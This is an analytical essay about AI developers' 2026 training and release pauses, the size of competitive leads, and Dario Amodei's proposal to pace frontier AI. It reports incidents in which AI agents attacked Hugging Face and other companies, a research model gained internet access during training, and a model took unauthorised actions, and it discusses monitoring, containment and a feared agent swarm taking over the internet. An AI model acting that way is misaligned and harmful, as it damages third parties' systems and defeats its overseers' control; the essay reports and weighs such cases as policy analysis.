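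Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors. It would be difficult to detect Anthropic using the rule in this appendix, because the company would be continuing as normal. In November, however, Anthropic delayed a model even though it had no significant lead over OpenAI or Google. The first promise in the appendix did not require a delay in that situation.

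### What the two companies held back

These are the main cases of restraint in 2026:

| Date | Company | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Two months, until the related Claude Fable 5 | Use by employees and selected partners |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
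| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Other training |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in November | Sales of existing models |
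| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, from the general public, but those skills didn't stay scarce for long. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. By May, GPT-5.5 had also completed the simulated company network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had used to test Mythos. OpenAI, which came close to matching Mythos, was not a careless developer but another leader with the second-best safety grade.

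OpenAI's summer pauses followed the attack by its agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing work on its own model because of its cyberattack capabilities.

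The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter security standards and let Astra work that met them continue, while a "significant number" of other Astra jobs stayed paused. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also reported that monitoring its models as a precaution added about 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

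OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that it had held back for more than two weeks on larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. But Astra itself began to reach customers on 3 September, so the summer's restrictions delayed its release by weeks at most.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, which it reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took actions nobody had authorised.

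In September, a mistake in network settings gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and restarted on 1 October, with no internet access during training. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, gives 20 September and says the halt lasted 11 days. The later date is probably right, because an 11-day halt starting on 20 September would end on 1 October.

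OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Unlike a pause in training, this decision came after the company had built the model. OpenAI kept whatever it had learned from building it, while customers and rivals gained nothing from the model.

### What has happened since October

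In late October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, despite its stricter containment. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 18 November it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

By 30 November, Anthropic had gone further, postponing pre-training of its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

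This delay was unusual because no incident caused it. Most of the year's pauses were responses to incidents, and a company may have little choice but to pause when its agents have just attacked strangers' computers. Anthropic had also listed its shares only 11 days earlier, and Amodei admitted that such delays were costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

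Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety and security work. Dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved sensitive models to isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Stolen weights would give a follower far more than distillation does, so securing them protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

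### Whether a less careful developer took the lead

In spring 2026, while Anthropic held Mythos back, GPT-5.5 Pro was the best model on general sale. Meta's and Moonshot's models were well behind it.

xAI came closest in the summer. Its Grok 4.6, released six days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, drew level with OpenAI's best public model but not with Anthropic's. If the restrictions on Astra delayed its release, they may have given xAI a few more weeks level with OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with a faster-moving Meta, but Meta didn't take the lead either.

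Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra didn't cost OpenAI its place for long, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shared the lead by late 2026.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google has the third-best safety grade, so it isn't one of the less careful developers by that measure. But KTVU reports that it disclosed attacks by Gemini on three companies in September, four months after they happened and only after a newspaper asked about them. If Google pulls ahead while Anthropic waits, people who think cautious developers fall behind will have a better example than before.

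### Why the pauses are a weak test

The pauses were very short compared with the followers' lag. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even a complete stop would have cost this much:

| Length of stop | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Two weeks | 0.6 points |
| Six weeks | 1.7 points |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 6 to 8 points behind the best public model in April, so a six-week pause by the leader could not have put Moonshot ahead, however careless Moonshot was. But the leading developers are often less than a month of progress apart, so one that paused for six weeks could easily lose first place to another.

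These pauses were also partial. OpenAI kept training smaller models, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research makes up for part of its six-week pause. Both companies paused some training in the summer, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead.

The effects of a pause in training may take months to become public. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of building its next model, so any resulting setback won't be visible until that model would have come out. The lead had not changed by early December, but that is almost no evidence of how much the delay will set Anthropic back.

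Companies also choose when to pause. A company that feared losing its position might never pause, so the pauses we can observe may be the ones that set companies back least. A halt ordered by a government at a bad moment for the company would be a better test of how much pausing sets a company back.

### Kimi K3 and the argument about China

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack five days later. The two events gave new arguments to both supporters and opponents of slowing down AI development.

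K3 strengthens the argument against restraint because it makes the American lead look small. If a Chinese company can publish a model that beats the best American ones on some tests, an American pause might hand China the lead. Freedom Bunker made the point sarcastically in November, suggesting that China would obviously obey Amodei's speed limit too.

This argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. *America First*, a post in the newsletter mtslive, questions that assumption, citing a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of how much different factors contributed to Chinese models after K3 came out. If his estimate is roughly right, mtslive argues, coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too. mtslive doesn't know how confident Leech is in his numbers, and nobody else has measured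 these contributions properly.

Moonshot's K3 is mixed evidence for both sides. Moonshot would have kept its own design skills during an American pause. But any help it got from Claude Fable 5 had to wait for Fable's release, so withholding a finished model may slow a company like Moonshot more than pausing the training of the next one. mtslive makes the related point that a laboratory can publish new capabilities more slowly without slowing its internal progress nearly as much.

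That would protect the American lead, but it wouldn't address all of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, so a rule about public releases wouldn't have stopped them.

### Amodei's proposal and the size of the lead

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. He says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it now does part of the work of building the next models. He also worries that in six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet if its abilities grew and its behaviour didn't improve.

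Amodei didn't support a pause in 2023, because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now argues that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which slows it down very little. The second step may need government help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Amodei says developers would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

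Coordination is important to the plan because the lead isn't big enough to allow an extra year or two. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says in his November essay that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason. A year-long American halt would use up most or all of the lead over Chinese laboratories, even allowing for the extra time followers need to catch up.

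Slowing down preserves more of the lead than stopping does, but it gains time more slowly. If American companies worked at three quarters of their normal pace, progress that would have taken six to 12 months would take eight to 16, giving safety researchers two to four more months before the swarm that Amodei fears. To gain a full year, the companies would have to keep to that pace for four years.

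Amodei wants to make up the difference by slowing China as well, mainly through export controls on chips. In a paper on possible futures for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Export controls make sense if Chinese developers are held back more by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of ideas, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from restrictions on its competitors.

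In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He asked Congress for a speed limit instead. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build its successors, except in safety work, and he wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans.

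### The replies

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. He particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. This argument differs from estimating the lead in months, because if followers slow down once they catch up, the leaders would have time to respond.

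Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part. If he would, his objection to a pause is mostly about rivals. If he wouldn't, the size of the lead matters less to his position than it seems to, and his real reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the proposed law itself. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects big laboratories to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. That worry is reasonable for rules that require expensive paperwork, but a speed limit that applied only to the leaders would help the companies behind them catch up.

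Amodei wants the law to require risk reports, but Zvi doubts that any wording would stop less careful developers such as xAI or Meta from satisfying the requirement with a document that means little. A waiting period is easier to check, provided that outsiders can see when a company finishes training a model and what it then uses the model for. That requires access inside the company, and Zvi reports that even Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given their embedded evaluators the full access the companies promised.
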